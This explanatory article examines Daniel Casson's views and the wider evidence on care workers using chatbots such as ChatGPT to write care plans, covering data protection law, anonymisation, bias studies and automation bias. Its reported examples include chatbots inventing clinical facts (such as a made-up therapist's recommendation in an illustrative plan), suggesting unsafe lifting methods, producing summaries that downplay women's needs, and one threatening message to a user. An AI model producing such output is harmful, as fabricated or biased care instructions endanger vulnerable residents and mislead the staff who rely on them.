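# Daniel Casson on the risks of using chatbots to write care plans

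## Who Daniel Casson is and what he has said about chatbots in care

Daniel Casson is a British consultant who advises on technology in adult social care, which is the practical, personal and emotional support that adults receive, at home or in a care home, because of a disability, illness or other need. He has taken a particular interest in generative AI, which produces new text, images or other material on request. He helped found the Oxford Project, a collaboration on the responsible use of generative AI in the sector. A particular concern there is that care workers and managers ask chatbots such as ChatGPT to write care plans.

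In *Daniel Casson*, a profile in his own words for the Global Observatory of Long-Term Care (GOLTC), Casson says his firm, Casson Consulting, dates from April 2019. He also describes himself as an adviser to Care England, a charity that represents care providers, and as joint coordinator of the Oxford Project. He runs the project with Caroline Green, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and Katie Thorn of the Digital Care Hub, which supports care providers in using technology. Casson chairs the project's group of technology suppliers and works with technology companies, councils, care providers and people who receive care. He is more an organiser and go-between than a researcher, and some of the people he works with have products to sell. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) directs care providers to the project's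 guidance.

### Care plans and the tools that can write them

A care plan is a written record of a person's needs and wishes and how staff should support them. For a man with dementia in a care home, it might set out how many staff should help him stand, what he can safely swallow, what help he needs with his medicines, what frightens him and what he likes to be called. An agency worker on a first night shift, who has never met him, will rely on the plan. His family may read it to see whether the home has understood him, and inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, the regulator in England, may read it to judge the home. He may be unable to correct it himself. A mistake in the plan can therefore lead staff to give him the wrong care, perhaps several times a day.

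Most care providers now keep these plans in digital social care records. Four in five providers have such records, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026).

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, is a text tool offered to everyone, unlike software built for care records. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the program composes a reply piece by piece, each time predicting a likely continuation from patterns in the text it was trained on. That text includes many documents that resemble care plans, so the program can produce a well-ordered plan for "a woman of 84 with Parkinson's disease" in seconds. It has only the information about a particular woman that the user types in or uploads, so anyone who wants more than a generic plan has to supply a real person's details.

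Software companies also sell generative tools made for care. In the University of Oxford's *Dr Caroline Green is keeping social care human* (2025), Green describes products that turn a caregiver's record of someone's day into a plan or report, which the caregiver would otherwise write by hand. Such a product may use the same kind of model as ChatGPT, but a care provider chooses it, signs a contract for it and can question the supplier, whereas a care worker can open a chatbot on a phone without a manager knowing.

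### The Care England article

Casson set out his early view of these tools in Care England's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social care in the UK*, a short blog article that he signed as the charity's digital development adviser. He had written for Care England about AI and the Care Quality Commission some years before. The ChatGPT article is undated, but March 2023 is likely. The file name of a portrait on the page includes a time stamp that works out to 7 March 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT's release, and the article's tone of discovery fits that time. The time stamp applies only to the picture, so it doesn't confirm when the article was published.

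Casson opens the article by admitting that, while preparing it, he asked ChatGPT for a 500-word blog on AI in social care and how care providers could use ChatGPT. He writes that the temptation to use the result "lock, stock and barrel" was "alarming", but he resisted it. He does not explain why it alarmed him, though he makes a small joke about the duty of candour, the legal duty of care providers to be open when something goes wrong, which suggests that he was thinking of honesty about authorship. He adds that he normally uses the tool to generate ideas and get past writer's block.

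Casson reproduced one paragraph of ChatGPT's text and labelled it clearly. It begins with ChatGPT as an aid to decisions about care, then moves straight to AI in general, which could analyse large volumes of data, identify people at risk of falls and recommend ways to prevent them. Systems that monitor for falls mostly use sensors and care records, and are different products from chatbots. Casson did not point out the change of subject, so a reader new to the field could have thought that ChatGPT did this work.

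He was more critical at the end of the article, where he also rejected ChatGPT's concluding paragraph, mainly because he thought the tool "biased in its positive portrayal" of what AI can achieve in social care. He partly blamed himself, since he had not asked for an unbiased critique. That explanation is generous to ChatGPT. Asking for criticism would probably have produced a more critical article, but it would not have ensured that the claims were true.

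The article contains another clue to the bias, though Casson does not treat it as one. The week before, he had led a seminar on AI in social care at which technology suppliers spoke, and he found it "amazing" how much of ChatGPT's text matched what they had told the audience. He took this as a good sign. But ChatGPT was trained on published text, so it presumably learned a good deal from suppliers' publicity. If so, its agreement with suppliers is poor evidence that either is right.

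Midway through the blog post, Casson complains that nobody had addressed how a tool such as ChatGPT might be used in everyday care, where it "could potentially write care plans for people, given the right information to input". He says the subject really interests him, but doesn't discuss it further. The condition about information deserved more attention, because a care plan requires information about an identifiable living person, much of it medical or intimate. Casson does not mention residents' personal data, consent, or who would check the plan before staff acted on it. It would be unfair to treat one hedged sentence in a short, early post as advice to go ahead. Still, he was writing for care providers under the name of the body that represents them, and he ended by encouraging them to try the tool.

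He also welcomed ChatGPT as a rival to Google, whose sponsored links irritated him. ChatGPT's answers appeared to him to be free of such links and to "give the facts as they see them". He acknowledged that some people detected biases in the information behind those answers, but he did not mention the fault now known as hallucination, in which a chatbot presents a false or invented statement as fact. Removing advertising does not prevent this. His praise also fits poorly with his judgement, a few lines later, that the tool had painted too rosy a picture.

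Casson asked readers to use ChatGPT "responsibly and with integrity" and to tell him how they got on. He hoped to compile examples of how care providers were using AI in their everyday work. He did not explain what responsible use would mean for a care home resident's plan.

### Who uses chatbots in care, and for what

By early 2024 some care providers were already doing what he had imagined. Green had found in a pilot study that they used chatbots such as ChatGPT to create care plans, according to Reuben College's *AI in Social Care event at Reuben opens up discussion*, and The Guardian reported on her work that March. The college, where Green is a research fellow, warns that staff may breach confidentiality when they enter personal data, and that carers may unknowingly do harm because a chatbot's guidance was faulty. It also lists relief from paperwork as a benefit, but its example is a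 phone app that detects pain in the faces of people who cannot speak, which is not a chatbot and does not write plans. The college does not say how many providers used chatbots for care plans.

The Oxford Project interviewed care workers to learn more about why they use generative AI. Casson, Green, Thorn and two others summarise the answers in the project's 2025 white paper, *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (Institute for Ethics in AI). Many care workers had not started using generative AI, mainly because they were unsure of the policies or had other systems to help them. Some used ChatGPT or a care-specific product for activity plans, care plans and meeting notes, which was reportedly especially common among care workers whose first language was not English. Others drafted letters and emails. Some looked up the symptoms of people in their care for ideas about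 what might be wrong, and some people reportedly talked to chatbots about their own problems as a form of mental health support.

These uses rely on the chatbot for quite different things. A care worker who knows a resident well but struggles with written English needs help only with the wording. The danger is that the chatbot slightly changes the meaning, which the worker may not be able to spot because its English is better than their own. A care worker who types in symptoms and asks what they might mean is relying on the chatbot for the knowledge itself, and has much less to check the answer against.

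The pressure behind all this seems to come from care workers' workload. In May 2024 the project's partners held a roundtable in Oxford for care workers. Gerlich, who heads the main organiser, The Care Workers' Charity, puts the number of care workers at 21 in *Exploring AI ethics in social care*. In the resulting statement, the charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024), the participants describe whole days without a break and a lot of unpaid work. They hoped that AI would reduce their administrative load and were confident that it would not replace them. They also told their peers to get their employer's written permission before using it, which fits the uncertainty about policy that had kept so many of the interviewed workers from using it.

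Evidence from 2026 suggests wider use, though none of it is a census. In *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, Lacey (2026) summarised what the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity that promotes good practice, heard in July and August. Contributors broadly agreed that people in the sector already use AI, both through formal tools and through "shadow use", which their employer has not arranged. They also recognised that a ban may drive staff to unmanaged use. Lacey drew on four discussions with suppliers, two with other sector bodies and one meeting of 54 people, most of whom seem to have come from local authorities. He says this is not a formal research study, and he does not count users. Because councils assess people's needs and arrange care, the findings reflect social workers' work more than that of care home staff.

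The only survey with figures specifically on chatbots comes from Birdie, which sells software to homecare agencies. In spring 2026 Birdie questioned 122 UK homecare providers and found that about 70% used AI. ChatGPT was the most common tool, at 63%, ahead of Microsoft Copilot at 47% and Google Gemini at 38%. Around half used AI to help shape care itself, including care plans and risk assessments. These figures don't show how many agencies write care plans with ChatGPT, because an agency could use ChatGPT for emails and a specialist product for plans. Birdie also has a commercial interest in the contrast it draws between consumer chatbots and software built for care. Even so, the survey suggests that ChatGPT use in homecare extends well beyond a few enthusiasts.

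Organisations close to Casson ran a smaller survey of managers. Lepone (2026), in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*, reports that most of the 26 care leaders surveyed used AI daily and felt somewhat or very confident with it, despite low levels of formal training. The Institute for Ethics in AI, the Digital Care Hub, Care England and a company called Serene Care took part in the research. Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders’ experiences of using AI published* says a fuller report with 20 interviews is due later in the year. The 26 respondents chose to answer questions about AI, so they cannot represent the whole sector. In its September 2026 guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care still described many providers as being at an early stage, with no AI in place.

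The best figure on shadow use comes from a neighbouring profession, social work. Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* describes a survey answered by 155 social workers, 24% of whom had used generative AI without direction from their employer. Nobody appears to have asked care workers the same question on any scale. Their share could be lower, since many spend little of the day at a keyboard, or higher, if fewer of them have an approved tool.

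### The Oxford Statement

The Oxford Project began with a meeting at Reuben College on 1 February 2024, which brought together representatives of thirty organisations and individuals in adult social care. It was the first in a series of events that Casson Consulting helped to organise. The Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) published the resulting statement, which Casson Consulting endorsed, along with Care England, The Care Workers' Charity and several suppliers of care software. The endorsement is good evidence that Casson agreed with the statement, but not that he wrote it.

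The signatories noted that people were already using chatbots to generate care plans and write meeting notes. They wanted AI to serve "augmentation", meaning that it should support and improve care, and they called for shared guidance by autumn 2024. They also asked for a compendium of learning from around the world, a larger version of the one Casson had wished for in his article. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the statement, Green said the work was urgent because inappropriate use of such tools would put at risk some of the values that define good care.

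The signatories said some risks come from the limitations of the technology, whose output may reproduce bias or be untrue or unsafe. They said other risks arise when people enter personal data, fail to get informed consent from those the output concerns, or fail to check the output for safety and reliability.

The distinction helps to show who can act on each risk. A care worker cannot stop a chatbot from inventing things, but a care provider can decide what its staff may type into one and who reads the result before it goes into a resident's record. In his article, Casson touched on the first group of risks when he discussed bias, but did not mention the second. He wrote that a useful care plan depends on having the "right information to input". A text that his firm later endorsed gives entering such information as an example of irresponsible use, at least when it is personal data.

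The two groups overlap, however. Failing to check a plan is dangerous only because the plan may be wrong, so that risk depends on both a fallible tool and a careless user. But a care worker who types a resident's personal history into a public chatbot may have wronged that resident even if the resulting plan is faultless.

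## Putting residents' personal information into a chatbot

A useful care plan needs details of a resident's health, habits and family, sometimes including a daughter's illness or a quarrel between sons. A care worker who types these details into a general-purpose chatbot sends them to an outside company. The care provider may have no lawful basis for that, no contract with the company and no consent from the resident. If so, the worker may have breached the resident's confidentiality even if nobody else sees the text.

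In his early article, Casson mentioned only "the right information to input". Green later gave the bluntest warning about what may happen to that information after a worker enters it.

### What happens to the text

A care worker might open ChatGPT on her own phone, with a free personal account, and type in a page of notes about a resident. We can trace what happens to the notes fairly closely from the published terms of OpenAI, the American company that owns ChatGPT.

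A resident's details leave the home as soon as a member of staff presses send. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, which covers British users, the company handles personal data on servers outside the UK, including in the United States. For a personal account, OpenAI is also the controller, which means it decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for it. Its legal basis for using the prompt to produce a reply is its contract with the account holder. The resident has no such contract and probably doesn't know that OpenAI holds his information.

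The conversation then stays in her chat history until she deletes it. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. A "temporary chat" doesn't appear in the history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Her manager can't control any of this, and if she changes jobs, she keeps the resident's notes in an account the home can't open.

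A limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors can read conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, answer support requests, deal with legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI logs this access, and the chance that anyone will open a particular chat is presumably small. But the company asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", and it is hard to think of a real care plan that contains none.

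Free accounts may also show advertisements, although Casson once praised ChatGPT for having no sponsored links. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers, but its own system can use the subject of the current chat to choose an advertisement. A care worker who asks about a resident's incontinence might therefore see an advertisement for pads.

A company may later train a model on conversations, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it predicts such text better. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may do this with chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. If a worker who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still use that exchange for training. The company says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but some may remain.

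For the notes to reach a stranger, OpenAI would also have to select that chat for training, its filters would have to miss the identifying details, and the model would have to memorise those details rather than just learn general patterns. Someone else would then have to type a request that led the model to reproduce them. Models do memorise some text, but they are much more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in the training data than one that appears once. The risk to any one resident is probably very low, but the home can't check whether a model has memorised the details and has no practical way to remove them.

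### Disclosure and leakage

The care worker has therefore certainly disclosed the notes to OpenAI, while a later leak through training is unlikely. People often confuse the two. The Guardian (2024) quoted Green in March as saying that if someone puts any type of personal data into a chatbot, "that data is used to train the language model", and that the chatbot could reveal it to somebody else.

Green's remark is too sweeping under OpenAI's 2026 terms. Users of personal accounts can opt out of training or use temporary chats, and according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company does not train on data from business accounts by default. Those terms are more than two years newer than the remark, so they don't show how accurate it was at the time. It is still a fair warning to a worker with a new free account and default settings.

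A manager who has heard an overstated warning about training, and then learns that staff can switch training off, may decide that personal accounts are safe for care plans. But the notes still go to OpenAI's servers, and the home still has no contract with the company.

Casson, Green and their three co-authors took more care a year later, in the white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI. In the passage on data privacy, they write that developers may have trained models on personal information, intentionally or not, and that a model might include or infer personal data in its output. The risk of inference is easy to overlook, but a chatbot given only a list of medicines that includes donepezil can work out that the person probably has dementia. The co-authors also warn that users may struggle to understand how these systems collect, store and share their data, and they don't claim that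 every prompt becomes training data. But in that passage they don't say plainly that a worker discloses a resident's data simply by sending it, or distinguish personal accounts from business ones, a difference a care manager would need to know about when choosing a tool.

### A care provider's legal duties

The main rules are in the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has explained them in guides. Some of these guides are under review because of a 2025 Act. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and Peacock (2026) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*.

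Health information is "special category" data, which needs extra protection. According to the ICO's *Special category data*, an organisation must have both a lawful basis, as for any personal data, and one of ten further conditions before it uses such data.

Explicit consent is only one of the ten conditions. In an example in the ICO's *What are the conditions for processing?*, a care home can instead rely on the condition for health or social care, provided that its staff are care professionals or owe residents a duty of confidence. A lack of consent therefore does not by itself make the use of a chatbot unlawful. This matters because consent has to be freely given, and a resident who depends on the home for washing and meals may not feel able to refuse. One with advanced dementia may be unable to consent at all.

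Necessity is a harder test to meet. The ICO expects the use of the data to be a reasonable and proportionate way of providing care, and to involve no more data than that purpose requires. A home can easily show that its staff need to know about a resident's swallowing, but it would have more trouble showing that they need to give that information to OpenAI when they could write the plan themselves or use the records system the home already pays for.

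That records system also raises the best objection to the argument set out at the start, because homes send residents' information to outside companies all the time and few people would call it a breach of confidence. But the home remains the controller of that information, and the software supplier is a processor, which handles it on the home's behalf. Under the ICO's *Contracts*, the two must have a written contract that obliges the processor to follow the home's documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, submit to audits, and delete or return everything at the end. A care worker with a personal account has accepted OpenAI's consumer terms in her own name, and the home has no contract with OpenAI. Her disclosure is wrong because nobody responsible for the records arranged it and the resident had no reason to expect it.

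A business account closes much of this gap. In its data processing addendum, in force since January 2026, OpenAI agrees to act as a processor, to report data breaches without undue delay, and to return or delete the data on the customer's instruction when the agreement ends. The customer guarantees that it has any consents and authorisations the law requires, so the home still has to decide whether the processing is necessary.

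The addendum states that "no sensitive data is intended to be transferred" to OpenAI unless a user includes it unexpectedly. But a home that wrote its care plans with a chatbot would be sending health data deliberately, every day. The contract may still be usable for this purpose, but a careful manager would first want OpenAI to say in writing whether it is.

Small homes may also get less control over their data. OpenAI lets customers on its Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans control how long it keeps their data, but it does not list ChatGPT Business, presumably the plan a small home would buy. It also does not list Business among the plans that let eligible customers choose to store their data in the UK.

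Before using any such account for care plans, the home should carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written examination of the risks to the people whose data it will use. Under the ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA?*, an organisation must do one when it combines innovative technology, including AI, with any of several warning signs. Two of these, sensitive data and vulnerable people, apply to almost every care home. Small homes are also covered, because large-scale use of data is a separate warning sign. According to NHS guidance, an organisation that skips a required assessment could face a fine or prosecution.

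A worker who tries out ChatGPT on a night shift bypasses the assessment, where somebody would have asked which account she was using. The assessment's answers can also go out of date. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten leading AI firms committed in October 2026 to improving their data protection after a call for evidence by the ICO.

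### Taking the name out

Even if a care worker leaves out a resident's name, the other details typed into the chatbot may still identify him. A home with 20 residents, for example, would probably have only one 83-year-old former railway signalman with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that causes falls and makes it hard to swallow or to look down.

Anyone who knows the home would recognise him. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, a person can be identifiable without a name if somebody can single him out from other people or link the details to another source. Both are easy here, because nobody else in the home has the disease and the local paper may once have run a piece about the signalman's retirement. The ICO lists press archives, social media and chatbots among the tools that a determined stranger might use. OpenAI also has the worker's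 email address and approximate location. If her employer issued the email address, it may name the home.

It would be unwise to call the prompt anonymous, because the man's disease is so rare and his occupation is known. The ICO does not, however, expect organisations to rule out every theoretical chance of identification, and it accepts that even a correct guess is not necessarily a disclosure of personal data. The same details can also be personal data in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's. An OpenAI contractor who came across the prompt would have little reason to look for the man and might not find him. But the home must consider anyone who might gain access to the text and the means they are reasonably likely to use to identify him.

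With a business account, where the chatbot company is the care home's processor, the ICO judges whether a prompt is personal data by what the home knows. The home knows who the resident is, so the prompt remains personal data however many details the worker removes. Removing details still limits the harm if something goes wrong.

She could go further by making the details general enough to fit several people, which the ICO calls generalisation. The example below uses invented numbers.

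| What the worker types | Residents who fit | What the plan loses |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 83, progressive supranuclear palsy, former railway signalman | 1 | His name |
| Man in his eighties, progressive supranuclear palsy | 1 | Why he gets up at three in the morning: he worked nights for thirty years |
| Person in their eighties with a neurological illness that affects balance and swallowing | 4 | That he cannot easily look down, so he misses food on a low table and trips over things at his feet |
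| Older person who needs help with walking and meals | 13 | Nearly everything that distinguishes him from his neighbours |

Removing the resident's job and exact age does not hide him from people who know the home, because his disease alone identifies him. Making the description fit four residents means leaving out the name of the disease, so the chatbot may suggest help better suited to someone with Parkinson's or a stroke. Even then, a relative or colleague may know enough to rule out the other three.

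The worker can add the missing details afterwards in the home's own records, but she then has to write the part of the plan that takes the most thought herself. This is least useful to care workers who use a chatbot because English is not their first language. They need help writing the sentences about the signalman, which they should not send to the chatbot.

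## Wrong, biased or unchecked care plans

A care home can buy a business account, sign a contract with the chatbot company, complete its impact assessment and still end up with a bad care plan. The plan may be wrong because it contains a false statement, recommends something unsafe or leaves out a fact that staff need. It may be biased, describing or treating some group of people differently in a way that their needs do not justify. The person who reads the draft may also over-rely on the chatbot and accept the plan without the checking that the task requires.

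A worker who knows the resident may spot a false statement in a care plan in seconds. Bias can be invisible in any single plan, because every sentence may be true, and it may appear only when somebody compares plans for many people. A worker can start to rely too much on the chatbot during a run of drafts that happen to be right.

### False, unsafe and missing instructions

In the white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI, Casson and his co-authors begin their account of errors with missing context. They write that language models don't understand the world, so their suggestions may sound reasonable but make no sense for a particular person, or even endanger them. For example, a chatbot might suggest a chair by the garden door for a man who likes the view, even though the staff all know he tries to walk home every afternoon.

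They add that such systems "cannot contextualise", which seems too strong a claim about the models of late 2026. A current chatbot can use a long set of notes, and it will probably suggest another chair if the notes mention the man's walks.

The authors also describe hallucinations, which they say range from wrong historical facts to dangerous medical advice, although many companies set up their public chatbots not to give such advice. In another of their examples, someone asks how to help a person up after a fall, and the chatbot may suggest a method that sounds sensible but isn't the safest. Good practice also changes, so a model trained on older text may recommend a method that the care sector has dropped.

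They give no figure for how often chatbots invent things, and a figure from early 2025 would now be out of date. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares AI models, consists of factual questions on health, law, business and other subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, had a rate of 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

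If two models with those rates each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, the model with the higher rate would get about 24 of the other 40 wrong, and the model with the lower rate would get one or two wrong. Only one rival answered more of the real questions correctly than Astra, but when Astra fails, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of none. Most care workers could not have switched to the safer model that autumn. In late October, Google was still releasing the Gemini 4 models only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

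The test uses factual questions, not care plans. A worker who wants a care plan supplies most of the facts, and the danger is that the chatbot will guess the missing ones. A model that often guesses in the test may well also guess when the notes leave out what a resident can safely swallow, but the test does not measure that.

Some researchers have tested chatbot-written care plans directly, though in nursing and not in social care. Abudari, Abu-abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET)*, gave eight chatbots the same eight invented patients. Nursing experts in Jordan then scored the 64 plans on 34 points, including whether the proposed care was safe. On a scale where 3 means good and 4 excellent, the averages ran from 2.99 for Microsoft Copilot to 3.44 for the paid version of PopAI, and the overall differences between chatbots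 could have been due to chance. Those marks are respectable for models that are now old, but a good average can hide a dangerous instruction that could harm a resident.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026) gave two newer chatbots, ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3, summaries of the records of 120 women who had recently given birth at a hospital in Xi'an, China. Three clinical experts rated the 240 resulting care plans without knowing which chatbot had written them. ChatGPT scored higher for safety and comprehensiveness, and DeepSeek for fitting the plan to the individual. A manager who chose the chatbot with the more personal plans might therefore have chosen the less safe one. The researchers concluded that chatbots may help to prepare first drafts, but that the drafts need clinical review.

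Their design made the task easier than it would be in a care home. They excluded cases with large gaps or unresolved contradictions in the records, put the rest into a standard template and told the chatbots to keep the content safe and specific. A night worker's notes on a new resident are likely to have both gaps and contradictions, which give a chatbot the most opportunity to add something plausible.

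Little is known about how often chatbots invent information when used in dementia care, which many care home residents need. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviews 11 studies, only two of which counted errors or hallucinations. In one, GPT-4 invented three scores on a standard test of memory and thinking, and an older Meta model invented 27. The other found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from carers. The review also cites evidence that models gave detailed responses to made-up clinical information in up to 82% of cases, so a chatbot may not flag a wrong diagnosis that a care worker types in.

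### Bias in records and plans

Casson and his co-authors attribute bias to the text that models learn from, and warn that a model can amplify the prejudices in it. Their example, a threatening message from Google's Gemini to a user, is alarming but does not show a chatbot treating one group worse than another. More helpfully, they add that the problem grows when the person who writes the prompt and acts on the answer is also biased.

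If a worker believes that a woman with dementia shouts to get attention and types that into a chatbot, it may return a tidy plan for managing "attention-seeking behaviour". The worker's prejudice would then look like professional advice, even though nobody has asked whether the woman is shouting because she is in pain.

The most detailed evidence from social care comes from *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from one London council and used a language model to produce a second version of each with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same illnesses and the same flat. Rickman excluded texts that would not make sense after a swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no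 longer matched in length.

Four models then summarised both versions of every portrait at six lengths. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019. They produced 29,616 summaries, which LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) mistakenly calls pairs. Since the two versions described identical needs, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

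Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women. BART's and T5's showed some, and Gemma's showed the most. The table gives some of Gemma's word counts, from 3,702 summaries for each gender.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
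| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

On average the gap is small, with Gemma using about 3.9 terms for physical health in a woman's summary and 4.1 in a man's. But some pairs of summaries differ much more. Gemma described one 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same person was presented as a woman, Gemma called her "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. A manager who had one free place and saw only those two summaries would probably give the place to the man.

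Rickman also searched all four models' summaries for diagnoses missing from the original texts and found 18, about one per 1,600 summaries. The search covered only 54 medical terms, so it would have missed an invented remark about how someone walks. Still, it suggests that Gemma's errors about women were mostly omitted illnesses, which a worker checking only for false statements would not notice.

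The study does not show that any woman received less care. Rickman told LSE that this could happen if social workers relied on biased summaries, and LSE says it is unclear which models councils use. The texts were also short, newer models have replaced all four that Rickman tested, and a summary of an assessment is not a care plan. The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma, two models of the same generation, will probably outlast the other findings, because it means that a care provider cannot judge one product by tests of another. Bias is common. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review, reports that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it.

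Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested for bias in care plans in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*. They had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for a heart patient who insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and home area but kept the medical situation the same. Plans for patients on low incomes were 10% less likely to recommend changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for older patients were 1.62 times as likely to include family support and 1.33 times as likely to mention pain management.

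Some of this may not be bias. A nurse might defend some of the differences by age, though it is harder to see why a poorer patient would need a calmer room less. Nursing experts rated 500 of the plans an average of 4.47 out of 5, so these were good plans that differed slightly between groups. An old model also wrote them for a single hospital scene, which is very different from planning someone's daily life in a care home.

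### Why readers let mistakes through

Casson does not use the term over-reliance in the white paper or in his Care England article, but he came close to a minor case of it when he was tempted to publish ChatGPT's draft unchanged. A care worker at the end of a double shift has much more reason to accept a draft unchanged than Casson, who was writing about his own field with no residents waiting for him.

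Researchers usually call the habit automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes it partly to fluent explanations, which make a model's output seem more credible. It also cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they already have a lot to attend to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

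*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often wrong AI advice misled medical experts. The experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In another 29, the advice led them to correct a mistake. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the experts must have given way in more than 7% of the cases in which it was wrong. Under time pressure they did not give way to wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger.

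These were specialists answering a narrow question, and they had formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's answer. A worker who asks a chatbot for a first draft has no earlier version to compare it with, which probably makes over-reliance more likely. However, there seems to be no comparable experiment with care workers and care plans.

Councils' experience with AI transcription, which turns a recorded conversation into notes, gives some idea of the errors that can reach official records. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute found enthusiasm for the time saved, but also hallucinations and bias. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the charity CARE's account of the same research,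 false warnings of suicidal thoughts had appeared in some of these records. Anyone present at the conversation should have been able to correct such a warning.

When a care worker writes in a second language, a chatbot's fluent English can hide a change in meaning. In care records, "supervision" usually means that a worker stays close and watches, while "assistance" means hands-on help. Suppose a worker types "I stay near when she wash" and the chatbot writes "requires assistance with washing". The worker keeps the new sentence because it looks more professional. Her manager might have asked about the clumsy original but sees no reason to question the polished version. Her colleagues start washing a woman who can wash herself, and in a few months the woman may no longer be able to.

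### Checking an invented plan

Mrs Hale is an invented 79-year-old resident with Parkinson's disease. A worker enters her notes into a chatbot the home has approved, and part of the result looks like this.

| The worker's notes | The chatbot's plan |
|---|---|
| Coughed on her tea on Sunday. Speech therapist came Tuesday, report to follow. | Offer mildly thick drinks, as the speech and language therapist recommended. |
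| Walks with frame and one carer. Freezes in doorways, counting to three gets her going. | Walks with a frame and the help of one carer. |
| Slipped in the bathroom last month, not hurt. | If she falls, two carers should hold her under the arms and lift her to her feet. |

The therapist's recommendation is invented, but it is believable because therapists do sometimes advise thicker drinks for people who cough when they swallow. If the report arrives on Friday and advises ordinary drinks, in small sips, with Mrs Hale sitting upright, staff will have given her thickened tea for three days. Many people dislike thickened tea, so she may have drunk too little.

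The worker would catch this by tracing each instruction back to its source, but not by just reading the plan through, since nothing in it sounds odd. She would find no advice from the therapist in the notes, and could then ring the therapist to ask what Mrs Hale should drink in the meantime.

The same check would miss the doorways, because the plan no longer mentions them. To find a missing fact, the worker has to go through the notes and look for each item in the plan. *AI in Home Care*, an evaluation of chatbots on the tasks of family carers, lists omitted and incorrect information as separate types of error. The omission here could matter as much as an incorrect fact, because a new carer who doesn't know about the counting may pull Mrs Hale forward when she freezes, and she could fall.

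If Mrs Hale does fall, the plan is for staff to lift her under the arms, which can hurt her shoulders and the carers' backs. The worker can see that the chatbot added this method, because there is nothing about lifting in the notes, but she needs training in moving and handling to recognise the danger. Staff should also check Mrs Hale for injuries before they move her. If the notes themselves are wrong, perhaps because Mrs Hale has needed two carers since the weekend, only she or somebody who has recently walked with her is likely to notice.

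### Training and responsibility for harm

Many of the care workers who spoke to the Oxford Project worried that they did not fully understand the technology's limits. In a statement published by The Care Workers' Charity, the care workers who met in Oxford in May 2024 had already warned their peers that a chatbot's information may sound reliable but be invented or out of line with good practice. They told them to "check and verify" it before acting.

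They expected employers to make that possible by giving all staff a basic awareness of AI if the company uses it, with further training for some and a contact person to support the rest. They also wanted AI to be covered in the Care Certificate, the standard introductory training for new care workers. Katie Thorn has likewise called for staff to learn to question what these tools produce. According to the statement, care workers often aren't paid for time spent in training, so a course on checking chatbots could easily be unpaid too.

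The care workers expected employers to take "full responsibility for any harm" from AI, provided that staff had followed the policies and procedures correctly. That is reasonable in a home that has a policy, but a worker in a home without one has no procedure to follow and, according to the statement, may risk liability if something goes wrong.

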